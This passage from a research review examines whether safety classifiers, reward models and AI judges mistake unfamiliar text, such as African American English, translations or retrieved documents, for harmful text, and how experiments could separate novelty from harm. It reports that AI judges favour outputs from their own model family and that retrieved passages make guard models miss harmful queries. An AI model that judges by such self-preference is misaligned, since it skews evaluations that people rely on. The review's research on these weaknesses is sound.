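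### Guard models differ in their usual error

Even on familiar text, guard models vary greatly in how readily they flag. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on English and Chinese prompts, taking the harmless ones from real conversations with chatbots. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 made far more false positives than misses, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard mostly erred by missing harmful prompts. An 8-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard had false-positive and miss rates between 9% and 10%. Sabadin and colleagues found false-positive rates of 57–69% for PolyGuard. They tested a different version of the model, but the choice of harmless text probably explains much of the difference.

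A model can also flag too much on one test and too little on another. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 models on 79,331 English texts. Qwen3Guard caught the most harmful texts, at 84%, and a small hate-speech classifier caught the fewest, at 16%. ShieldGemma, which flagged too much in *TRACE*, missed 55% of the harmful texts here and flagged only about 12% of the harmless ones. Gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75% of the harmful texts, although it had flagged nine tenths of the harmless OR-Bench prompts.

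The labels in Harsh and colleagues' study are weak evidence of whether a text is harmful. All of the study's harmless texts came from one dataset and were labeled harmless because Perspective API, an older classifier, had given them low scores. A false positive in this study therefore means only that a guard model disagreed with Perspective API.

In the same study, Qwen3Guard caught 84% of harmful texts when the researchers counted its "controversial" label as a flag (the strict setting) and 47% when they did not (the loose setting). Calculated from the precision figures they report, its false-positive rate was about 46% with the strict setting and 7% with the loose one. That gap is larger than any difference between languages in Sabadin and colleagues' results for the guard models. A comparison of familiar and unfamiliar text must therefore use the same model and setting for both, or a change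 of setting could look like an effect of novelty.

### Medical and legal text

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three small guard models on 1,000 harmless clinical questions and 1,100 high-risk medical queries. Llama Guard 3 flagged 7.4% of the harmless questions, ShieldGemma 5.3% and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.8%. Each caught at least 97% of the high-risk queries.

A hospital would notice if its system blocked one clinical question in 14. But the study did not test the same models on a matching set of everyday questions, so it cannot show that medical language raised the rate. Clinical questions also often mention overdoses, injuries and poisons, which could cause false alarms in plain English too.

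Results for legal text vary much more between models. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a safety dataset unrelated to the PolyGuard model, includes a set of harmless cases from the legal domain. Llama Guard 2 flagged all of them, Llama Guard 4 flagged 87.5%, and the original Llama Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none. The reported rates suggest that the set has only about 40 cases. Even so, a general penalty on unfamiliar text should have raised most models' rates, but the rates range from 0% to 100%, even within the Llama Guard family.

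Medicine and law are also mild tests of novelty, because both fields publish enormous amounts of text online.

### When harmless documents surround a prompt

Many chatbots look up documents related to a user's question and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The guard model may then have to judge a short question surrounded by pages of encyclopaedia text, a format that could be unlike most of its safety training data. If guard models mistake an unfamiliar format for danger, they should flag these prompts more often.

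She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, found that guard models can make the opposite error, missing harmful queries when other text is added. They tested three Llama Guard models and two general OpenAI models instructed to act as guards. For each of 6,795 harmful queries, they compared the verdicts with and without five added Wikipedia passages. On average, the verdict changed for 10.9% of queries, and 72% of the changes were from correct to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, on 24% of queries.

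The researchers then repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries from XSTest and OR-Bench. About 14% of verdicts changed, but this time only a third of the changes were from "safe" to "unsafe", and the false-positive rate fell. The added passages thus pushed verdicts towards "safe" for both harmful and harmless queries, whereas an additive penalty on unfamiliar input would push them towards "unsafe".

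She and colleagues suggest two explanations. Guard models may have learned to associate informative, encyclopaedic prose with harmlessness, which would be a spurious association that pushes them toward "safe". Or the more complicated input may make the models less certain, and they may default to "safe" when uncertain. The second explanation would be a novelty effect, but one that lowers risk scores.

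Two further tests help separate these explanations. In the first, a single document already had much of the effect, and adding up to nine more made little further difference for most of the models. If length and complexity had caused the changes, the extra documents should have caused many more of them. The second test replaced the relevant passages with random ones, which should make the input stranger. On harmful queries, random passages changed fewer verdicts than relevant ones for three of the five models and more for the other two. Strangeness alone therefore explains the changes poorly, and the reassuring tone of the added text remains a plausible explanation.

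## Do reward models score unfamiliar text lower?

Reward models score some unfamiliar text lower and some higher. When researchers used a set of rules to rewrite chatbot responses in African American English, all 17 reward models they tested scored the originals higher. But when another team scored professional translations of the same benchmark, responses in Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew earned higher rewards than the English ones, which a general penalty on unfamiliar text cannot explain.

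### Chatbot responses rewritten in AAE

Mire and colleagues started from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. They removed the programming examples, because changing keywords would break the code. They converted the remaining prompts and responses into AAE using ten grammar rules, such as dropping "is", and ten rules for spellings that reflect pronunciation, such as "deh" for "the". In earlier work, AAE speakers had checked samples of the rules' output.

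Accuracy here is the share of prompts for which a model gives the better response the higher reward. It fell for all 17 models when the text was in AAE, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Both responses were in AAE, so an equal penalty on each cannot explain the drop. The models were slightly worse at telling good responses from bad ones in AAE, either because the rewards were closer together or because random errors were larger.

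All 17 reward models gave higher average rewards to responses in standard English than to their AAE versions, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. An effect size is the average difference divided by a standard deviation. If that is the standard deviation of the differences, and the differences are roughly normally distributed, the standard English version scores higher about 67% of the time at an effect size of 0.44 and 85% of the time at 1.03.

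The dialect of the prompt made little difference. Effect sizes in favour of the standard response ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 after a standard-English prompt and from 0.34 to 0.85 after an AAE prompt. If the models were only giving lower scores to responses that did not match their prompts, the AAE response would have scored higher after an AAE prompt.

The lower rewards do not show that the models treated AAE as dangerous. When a user asked where to euthanise a sick dog, one model scored a sympathetic answer higher in standard English but a flat refusal higher in AAE. Two other models became less cautious in AAE. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one of them scored a refusal higher in standard English but the response that supplied "1234" higher in AAE. The other switched from a cautious reply about interpreting blood tests to an eager offer to read them. A model that associated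 AAE with danger should have favoured caution each time. Mire and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each kind of error is.

### Human-written AAE

The scoring advantage for standard English mostly disappeared on text produced by people instead of rules. Mire and colleagues also tested tweets and transcribed speech in AAE, each paired with a standard-English version written by a person. Effect sizes on these pairs ranged from −0.65 to 0.34. Six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. The texts had no prompts, so the researchers scored them as responses to an empty prompt, and it is not known how that affects a reward model's scores.

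They also correlated each text's reward with a dialect classifier's estimate of how much it resembled AAE. They write that a negative correlation means a model favours AAE, but this appears to be a slip, because the three models in their table with the strongest preference for human-written AAE have large positive correlations. Going by the table, nine of the 17 models gave lower rewards to human-written texts that looked more like AAE, and eight gave higher ones.

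Some of the spread may come from mixing two kinds of reward model. Five of the 17 are chatbots trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot on preference data without building a separate reward model. The implied reward for a response depends on how much more probable it is under the trained chatbot than under the model the chatbot started from. If a dialect lowers that probability by the same factor under both models, the reward doesn't change. All five had below-median preferences for standard English on the rule-translated text, and three of them had the strongest preferences for human-written AAE.

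That cancellation does not make implicit reward models more reliable. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* presents theory and experiments in which they rely more on superficial token features and often do worse when the wording shifts. In Mire and colleagues' results, however, the five DPO models and the 12 others lost about the same accuracy in AAE, roughly 4 points.

### Dialect in the prompt

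Newer reward models have weaker and less consistent preferences between dialects, at least when the dialect is in the prompt. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten of them, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 1,200 reasoning problems that exist in both standard English and African American English (AAE). The AAE versions were clearly less familiar to language models. Nine base models assigned them lower probability, by an average of 0.56 nats (natural-log units) per token, so an AAE token typically had a little over half the probability of a standard English one.

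Elle gave each reward model the same correct answer twice, once after the standard version of a problem and once after the AAE version. Five models gave a higher reward after the standard version, three after the AAE version, and two showed no significant difference. On average, rewards were higher after the standard version for programming problems and slightly higher after the AAE version for logic and planning, while mathematics showed no significant difference. No subject had an effect size above 0.25, although Elle's test statistics imply effects of up to about 0.4 for individual models.

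The AAE version was more surprising than the standard version in 96% of pairs, so if surprise lowered rewards, the standard version should have had the advantage in every subject. The preference also depended on which model training started from. Of two reward models from the research institute Ai2, the one built on a base version of Llama favoured standard English, while the one built on its instruction-tuned version favoured AAE.

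In a further test, Elle asked the reward models to score single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts got higher rewards than tokens that appeared only in the standard ones, with an average effect size of 0.27. But the two lists differ in meaning as well as familiarity. The dialect list included "Lil" and the standard list included "Calculate", which is an odd answer to that question in any dialect.

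In the earlier paper *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in the vocabularies of ten reward models as an answer to almost the same question. They found that the models overvalued common tokens. Reward models may therefore have some preference for familiar words that differences in meaning can easily outweigh.

### Why the dialect results differ

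| | Rule-translated AAE | Human-written AAE | AAE in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Mire and colleagues | Mire and colleagues | Elle |
| Material | Chatbot responses | Tweets and speech | Reasoning problems |
| Models favouring standard English | 17 | 6 | 5 |
| Models favouring AAE | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Models with no significant preference | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Effect size (positive favours standard English) | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 | At most 0.25 either way, by subject |

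The translation rules probably account for part of the large effect in the first column. The dialect classifier gave the rule-translated responses an average AAE score of 0.10, compared with 0.06 before translation and 0.39 for the human-written AAE. One translated refusal says that a PIN should be known only "to deh owner of deh device", which combines a chatbot's formal phrasing with a spelling few people would use in such a sentence. A reward model could score this lower because it is bad writing in any dialect. Mire and colleagues did not score responses with a similar number of random errors for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the penalty is specific to AAE.

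It also matters whether the dialect appears in the prompt or the response. Reward models learn only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so training does not determine how the same answer should score after two different prompts. Elle's test makes that comparison, so we would expect the direction of its results to be unstable. Mire and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed the response, so they measured a difference in scores that training does determine. That difference is also the one that affects a chatbot, which learns to choose among responses to the prompt it has received.

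Their result is therefore more relevant than Elle's to what chatbots learn, but translation errors could also distort it more easily. Neither study had human-written AAE responses to ordinary chatbot prompts, which would avoid both problems. Reward models may also have improved between the two studies, but no model appears in both, so the effect of newer training can't be separated from that of the different tests.

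### Higher rewards for Hindi than for English

Languages vary much more in familiarity than dialects do. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models and four AI judges on the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using RewardBench and professional translations of it. AI judges are general language models that score or compare responses according to written instructions.

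The rewards were higher in languages with less text online. Across languages, the rank correlation between the average reward and a language's share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, was −0.81. English had the lowest average. The AI judges showed a similar but weaker pattern, with gaps of about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Two more judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, also scored English among the lowest and Hindi among the highest.

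These differences barely showed up in accuracy, because both responses to a prompt were in the same language and their scores rose about equally. One Skywork reward model ranked the responses correctly for 93% of English safety prompts and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But when Zhou and colleagues applied a single threshold to all languages, 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed. In one case, the worse response to the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter would have blocked it only in English. The danger of using a reward model as a safety filter in unfamiliar languages is that it lets too much through.

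Zhou and colleagues suspect that a model applies a looser standard to responses when it is uncertain. Rewards tended to be higher when the underlying language model assigned the text a lower probability, and when measures of uncertainty that do not depend on tokens were higher. But low probability is only part of the explanation, because the language of the text still predicted the reward after they accounted for probability, and within a single language the relationship between probability and reward varied with the model and the subject.

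The same pattern could appear if the reward model reverts to a default reward on unfamiliar text and that default is higher than the average English reward. Poor responses would then gain more than good ones. This may have happened with the response about free speech, but average rewards can't show whether it happened in general. The comparison is also between responses to different prompts, so training doesn't determine the size of the shift. Still, a shift that follows the amount of online text this closely is unlikely to be an accident of training.

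The contrast with AAE is striking because both studies used RewardBench and included BTRM, a reward model built on Qwen 2. One plausible explanation is that a professional translation reads as competent Hindi, while rule-translated AAE reads as English with mistakes. If raters prefer polished English, a reward model can learn to treat nonstandard grammar as a sign of a poor response. That would be a spurious association or a bias copied from the raters, and it would lower rewards for AAE without affecting Hindi.

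### Accuracy and confidence

The earliest evidence on this subject concerned how well a reward model ranks unfamiliar responses, not how high it scores them. In 2023, LeVine and colleagues tested a small reward model, trained to judge English summaries, on machine translations into French, Spanish and German. They measured its accuracy and its calibration, meaning how closely its confidence in its choices matched that accuracy.

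| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses hurt reward model performance much more than unfamiliar prompts did. This supports the idea that Elle's effects were small partly because the dialect was in the prompt.

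LeVine and colleagues then inserted, deleted and replaced random words to make the text gradually stranger. With moderate changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With extreme changes, confidence also dropped sharply and was again close to accuracy. A model that scores both responses more equally when the input is very strange would behave this way. But by then the responses were close to nonsense, so the original preference between them may no longer have been valid.

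This was one small model, and multilingual reward models have since become much better at ranking translated responses. Those that Zhou and colleagues tested often exceeded 90% accuracy across languages. Developers usually validate reward models by accuracy alone, so they can more easily overlook the shifts in absolute reward when accuracy is high.

### Do AI judges favour predictable text?

Developers increasingly use AI judges to produce preference data and rank chatbots, so a judge's bias toward familiar text could pass to models trained on its choices. This bias could affect the choice most when two responses are equally good. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) notes that reward models do not learn to recognise such ties and tend to give the responses quite different scores.

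Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied why language models favour their own writing when they judge answers. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to the same question. As a judge, GPT-4 picked the same answer as people 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer, but 42.5% of the time when they preferred a rival's.

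To test whether familiarity was the cause, the researchers grouped the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. They then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the same answer in each group. Of the six judges for which they could calculate perplexity, four favoured the less surprising answer more strongly than people did. For most of the judges, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. Later tests with several Llama models also found a stronger preference for the less surprising answer than people had.

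Comparing judges with people controls for preferences they share, including any reasonable preference for clear writing, but not for features, such as a particular tone, that judges value more than people do and that happen to go with low perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues also could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, so the perplexity explanation remains untested for that judge.

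*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) controls for response quality by keeping the responses the same and changing only the judge. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared responses from all four families. Responses gained an average of 6.7 percentage points with a judge from their own family, compared with the other three judges, and adjusting for human judgements of quality did not reduce this advantage.

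On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to each token in responses from their own model family as in responses from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. They present this result as descriptive, not causal, since predictable text may share other features that make a judge more likely to choose it. Response order also affected the judges' choices. Swapping it changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

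### Does post-training create the taste?

If people who rate responses favour typical text, training on their ratings should make judges favour it more. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through the later stages of training. At each stage, the model wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

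After training, the models' writing became more predictable, but their judgements hardly changed. Stories by the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7% to 9% less surprising per token to a base model from the other family, and those by the trained Zephyr versions were 24% to 25% less surprising. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained version's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. The uncertainty allows for growth of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

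This does not contradict Wataoka and colleagues, who studied finished models and did not examine when the preference for predictable text developed. OLMo-2's base model already slightly favoured predictable stories, by roughly 2 points for an average pair, while Zephyr's did not. However, both families are small, and the study had only ten story prompts. The two stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so an apparent preference for predictable writing could partly or wholly reflect a preference for writing from an earlier or later stage.

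Asking the judges which text was more "creative" caused a more serious problem. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether the judges could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. When asked which was better, every judge chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, none of the trained judges reliably chose the real story, and one Zephyr judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Scrambled text is extremely unfamiliar, so the wording of the question can reverse any penalty for unfamiliarity.

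The researchers also tried to produce stories that were less predictable but just as good, but could not do so reliably. Making Zephyr's word choices more random made its stories more surprising, but one contradicted itself by describing a river that was on the map, had not existed for centuries and had somehow been erased. In blind readings of eight pairs, the researchers preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that favours predictable stories may therefore often be right, which makes correlations between surprise and reward harder to interpret.

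### Harmlessness training and dialect

Most of the reward models above learned from general preferences, not from judgements of harm alone. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing for danger. They trained chatbots on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness and measured how the chatbots' attitudes to AAE speakers changed.

They gave a model a tweet in AAE or its standard-English equivalent and asked it to complete a sentence about the writer. For a trait t, such as "brilliant", the association with AAE is the average over matched pairs of

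log [P(t | AAE tweet) / P(t | standard tweet)]

A positive value means the model links the trait more strongly with African American English (AAE) than with standard English. Before the preference training, Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with standard English. Three training methods left this pattern largely in place, as did a longer run and a different safety dataset. Translating the training data into AAE shifted the associations somewhat, but the overall pattern remained. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights, so training all the weights might have changed more.

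One of the three methods used OffsetBias, a reward model that Mire and colleagues also tested. It scored standard English higher in both of their datasets, and it was the model that favoured the needless refusal about the sick dog. Yet training with it barely changed Llama's associations. This may be because a chatbot that writes almost entirely in standard English rarely produces the responses that such a reward model would penalise. The study also measured attitudes towards speakers, and a chatbot can associate a writer with unflattering traits without treating the text as dangerous.

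Christian and colleagues tested how reward models score single-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. In one model, "blacks" scored −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31, while "LOVE" scored 4.56. The researchers suggest that harmlessness training may have lowered the scores of words for some groups of people. Those words are common, so a spurious association with hateful text explains the low scores better than novelty does.

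None of these studies compared a reward model trained only on harmlessness with one trained only on helpfulness, using the same base model and the same unfamiliar responses. Zhou and colleagues included safety prompts but scored them with general reward models. The comparison is feasible, since Tanwar and Atanasova have already trained separate reward models for the two goals. If unfamiliarity lowered only the harmlessness reward, that would be evidence that the model mistakes the unfamiliar for the dangerous, whereas a drop in only the helpfulness reward would mean that the model rates unfamiliar responses as worse answers, not as more dangerous ones.

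## How can a test separate the effect of novelty from the effect of harm?

To test whether unfamiliarity itself changes a score, researchers need to vary how familiar a text is while keeping its harm the same. They could start with harmless and harmful texts and write several versions of each, from ordinary to very unfamiliar, without changing the meaning. People who know the unfamiliar form would confirm how harmful each version is. The researchers would then score every version, along with copies containing random typos, and estimate the effect of novelty separately for harmless and harmful texts. They would also retrain the classifier on examples of the unfamiliar form to see whether the effect disappeared. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) carried out most of these steps in *Not Safe for All* for filters that screen prompts to image generators, but no speakers of the dialects they used checked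 the texts.

### Choosing a measure of novelty

Surprise is the easiest measure to calculate, because it requires only the text and a base model. But it reflects the base model's training corpus, not the labelled examples used to train the harm classifier. It also depends on how confident the base model is. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed a model through training and tested it on out-of-distribution inputs. The most accurate version had some of the highest surprise scores, because a confident model's errors raise surprise sharply. Surprise also doesn't distinguish between kinds of unfamiliar text. Elle found that AAE and random character errors raised models' uncertainty by similar amounts, although AAE lowered their accuracy more.

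Another measure of novelty is the distance from a text to the nearest training examples. A model turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, and texts with similar vectors count as close. Embeddings reflect both wording and meaning, and the two are hard to separate. When Kim and colleagues rewrote harmless prompts in Chicano English, the average similarity between a prompt and its rewrite was 0.61, barely above the 0.56 for two different prompts in the same category, such as two food scenes. Yet when another model translated the rewrites back, an automated check found the same content in 93% of them.

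The third option is a discriminator, like the one Kang and colleagues trained to tell training examples from test examples. It requires access to the training data, which many developers keep private. It can also rely on trivial differences. For example, if only the test texts lack full stops, it could separate the two sets perfectly and reach the maximum score of 1 for text that is hardly strange. Kang and colleagues also averaged the score over a whole dataset, so the result doesn't rank individual texts.

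Any of these measures is easier to interpret when researchers know what the classifier was trained on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained their own guard models on 85,164 labelled conversations and deliberately left out certain kinds of failure. They then used a language model to check samples of the training data for examples of those failures that had slipped through. Their test data include 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which could be paired with the English originals.

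### Keeping the harm the same

The cause of a change in score is easier to identify if the text is made unfamiliar in steps. A Scots speaker could write a soup recipe in standard English, then with a few Scots words, then with Scots vocabulary throughout, and finally with Scots grammar and spelling as well. If distance from the training data raises the score, the score should rise gradually. A sudden jump when one word appears would suggest a spurious association with that word.

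The way test texts are written can also produce a difference that looks like an effect of language. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, found a false-positive rate of 4.3% for texts originally written in Ukrainian and 1.3% for English texts. But the rate for Ukrainian translations of the English texts was 0.8%. All the false positives in the original Ukrainian came from harmless texts that differed only slightly from harmful ones, so the difficulty of those texts probably explains the higher rate better than the language does.

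Existing pairs need checking too. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) argues that a set of paired AAE and standard-English texts used in earlier audits does not meaningfully measure dialect bias. Even a good translation can introduce a sensitive word. One of Kim and colleagues' harmless prompts describes a boy doing a "dynamic jump trick" on a skateboard, which became "a sick jump trick and stuff" in AAE. The filter's risk score rose from 0.05 to 0.92, but the word "sick" might account for some of the increase.

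Text length can also confound the test. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that toxic comments tended to be shorter, so a classifier can learn to treat shortness as a sign of toxicity. Researchers can remove most of this problem by giving the familiar and unfamiliar texts the same number of words. Matching token counts instead could create a new problem, because language models often split unfamiliar spellings into more tokens, so researchers would have to shorten the unfamiliar text.

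People who know the language may still disagree about harm. Sabadin and colleagues report that native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences in the French part of Multilingual HateCheck as hateful. Researchers can drop such disputed texts or analyse them separately. The right label can also depend on who is speaking. For example, Sabadin and colleagues note that "don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming from an unknown adult but innocent from an older sibling planning a surprise. Raters and the classifier should therefore see the same context.

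### Typos as a control

If strangeness alone raises the risk score, random typos should raise it about as much as a dialect that is equally far from standard English. Kim and colleagues tested this with 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts, which GPT-5.4 translated into five English dialects. For each translation, they added typos to the original prompt until its embedding was as far from the original's as the translation's was. They repeated this with five random sets of typos.

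The table shows the change in the false-positive rate, in percentage points, for two of the filters. On the original prompts, the rate was 15.6% for NSFW-T and 3.8% for LatentGuard.

| Dialect | NSFW-T, dialect | NSFW-T, typos | LatentGuard, dialect | LatentGuard, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +3.5 |
| AAE | +16.8 | 0.0 | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| Singaporean English | +5.7 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +3.4 |
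| Indian English | +0.1 | +0.1 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Jamaican English | −7.5 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +5.2 |

NSFW-T clearly responded to something other than distance from the originals. Typos hardly affected its false-positive rate, and Jamaican English lowered it, even though Jamaican English was the second furthest from the originals by the embedding measure. Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters penalise features of particular dialects rather than unfamiliar input in general.

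LatentGuard fits that conclusion less well. Kim and colleagues call the effects of typos negligible, but typos raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate from 3.8% to between 6.3% and 8.9%. They also lowered the share of harmful prompts it caught, from 37.3% to between 33.6% and 35.8%. Strangeness alone seems to have a small compression effect, bringing the two rates closer together.

Typos are an imperfect control for harmful text, however, because they can damage the words that make it recognisably harmful. When typos changed "grotesque, fleshy monster" to "grotgsque, flesy monster", NSFW-T's score fell from 0.77 to 0.13. A better control would put typos only in words that have little to do with the harm. The match in distance also depends on the embedding model. Kim and colleagues measured distance with CLIP, a model of images and text, but the typos and dialects may not be equally distant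 in DistilBERT, the language model NSFW-T is built on.

### Why harmless texts are not enough

Suppose an experiment gives these average risk scores:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.15 |
| Harmful | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

Researchers who tested only harmless texts would conclude that novelty raises the risk score. They might recommend subtracting 0.15 from the score of every unfamiliar text, which would bring the harmless average back to 0.05 but lower the harmful average to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.50, this correction could let through many harmful texts the classifier had been catching.

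The four averages show compression, with the gap between harmful and harmless texts shrinking from 0.85 to 0.40, or 47% of its original size. The harmful and harmless averages each moved 53% of the way towards 0.33. We would expect this if the classifier were reverting to the base rate and about a third of its training examples were harmful.

Whenever the gap shrinks, we can calculate a middle value from the two changes in score, so finding one isn't enough to confirm the explanation. Borderline texts provide a further test. If they average 0.50 in familiar form, the same compression should lower their average to about 0.41 in unfamiliar form.

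A regression can estimate the same quantities:

s = β₀ + β₁N + β₂H + β₃(N × H) + error

Here s is the risk score, N is 1 for unfamiliar texts and 0 for familiar ones, and H is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones. In the example, β₀ is 0.05, β₁ is 0.15, β₂ is 0.85 and β₃ is −0.45. Novelty changes the score by β₁, or 0.15, for harmless texts and by β₁ + β₃, or −0.30, for harmful ones. If novelty raised the score equally for both, β₁ would be positive and β₃ would be near zero.

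The term β₃(N × H) is called an interaction. Without it, a regression on equal numbers of harmless and harmful texts would estimate a single novelty effect of −0.075, which is wrong for both kinds of text.

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a high score has less room to rise than a low one, which can create an apparent interaction. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis with log-odds. In the example, novelty raises the log-odds of harmless texts by 1.56 and lowers those of harmful texts by 1.79, so the compression appears on both scales. If novelty had raised both by 1.56, the harmful average would have risen only from 0.90 to 0.98, and the regression on probabilities would have shown a negative β₃ even with no compression in the log-odds.

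### Applying the regression to reward models

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used a similar regression to find out which features of a text raise its reward. GPT-4 Turbo marked the texts in 160,800 pairs of conversations for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then fitted

r(t) = αᵢ + Σ βₖ xₖ(t) + error

Here r(t) is the reward for text t, and xₖ(t) is 1 if the text has feature k and 0 otherwise. Each pair i has its own baseline, αᵢ. The two texts in a pair share most of their content, so the baseline removes differences in topic between pairs and leaves only the comparison within each pair, which is what reward models learn from.

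Revel and colleagues fitted the regression to a small reward model before and after its training on these conversations. Before training, harmless texts scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones with the same other features. After training, they scored 2.09 points higher, and the advantage for eloquent texts fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. The comparison helps show which preferences came from this stage of training.

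The study did not measure novelty, but other researchers could add surprise and its interaction with harmlessness to the list of features. If surprise also lowered rewards before preference training, the preference data could not be the original cause.

The regression works poorly when features nearly always occur together, so Revel and colleagues removed any feature if the others could predict more than 80% of its variation. A study of novelty and harm has to keep both, so it needs a dataset in which harmless texts are as likely to be unfamiliar as harmful ones, and matched pairs guarantee this balance.

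Revel and colleagues also had a language model change the tone but not the meaning of 1% of the conversations, and analysed those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with human preferences was 71% on the rewritten texts and 74% on the full dataset. Researchers could use the same method to change familiarity instead of tone.

The labels are the weak point. Some changed when a different language model assigned them, and GPT-4 Turbo marked both texts as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. If a labelling model misses harm more often in unfamiliar text, the regression will count some of the effect of harm as an effect of novelty.

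### Changing the training data

A regression can show that scores vary with novelty, but retraining the classifier is a better test of the cause. Dixon and colleagues did this in 2017 for words such as "gay", which appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data but only 0.5% of all comments. They trained one classifier on 127,820 Wikipedia discussion comments, a second on the same comments plus 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected words, and a third on the same comments plus 4,620 random passages. They trained each version ten times because random differences between training runs can change the results.

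They measured the bias by adding up how far each word's false-positive rate was from the overall rate. The targeted passages reduced this total by 29%, while the random ones increased it by 5%, so the improvement came from the content of the new data and not just the amount. Differences in miss rates between words also shrank, by 16%. Jigsaw later used the method in Perspective API, and Borkan and colleagues found that it reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

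The experiment can't separate the effect of having few harmless examples from the effect of a spurious association, because the targeted passages both added harmless examples of each word and lowered the proportion of its examples that were toxic. Adding toxic and harmless examples in the existing ratio would help to separate the two effects.

| Data added | Expected result if scarcity is the cause | Expected result if association is the cause |
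|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | No change | No change |
| Harmless examples of the form | Fewer false positives | Fewer false positives |
| More examples in the existing ratio | Fewer false positives | Little change |

Researchers should also test with harmful texts in the unfamiliar form after each change. A classifier trained on hundreds of harmless Scots texts and no harmful ones may learn to treat Scots as a sign of safety.

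In their retraining experiment, Kim and colleagues started with a training set that contained no dialect, so the classifier had no labels from which to learn to associate dialect with harm. They trained copies of DistilBERT on the same number of prompts each time but replaced some of the standard-English prompts with dialect ones.

| Share of dialect prompts | Average gap in false-positive rate between dialects and standard English |
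|---|---|
| 0% | 11.5 points |
| 0.5% | 5.2 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points |

The classifiers trained without dialect flagged harmless dialect prompts too often but caught harmful prompts equally well in every variety. An additive novelty effect would produce this pattern. Including only about 40 dialect prompts in training, the 1% in the table, almost eliminated the gap. The results varied a lot between the ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 7 points for the classifiers trained without dialect.

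Another plausible explanation is that the classifiers learned to recognise harmless prompts by their photographic style. The harmless prompts were image captions that GPT-5.4 had expanded into lists of keywords and photographic terms, while the harmful ones came from a different dataset and, in the published examples, read more like ordinary sentences. Translation sometimes removed the photographic style, as when "indoor candid food portrait" became "inside the house" in Chicano English. Several of the classifiers trained on some dialect text were more than 99.9% accurate, which suggests that the two kinds of prompt were easy to tell apart. DistilBERT could also have associated dialect with harm before this training began. To rule out photographic style as the cause, researchers would need harmless and harmful prompts from the same source and in the same style.

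### How many texts a test needs

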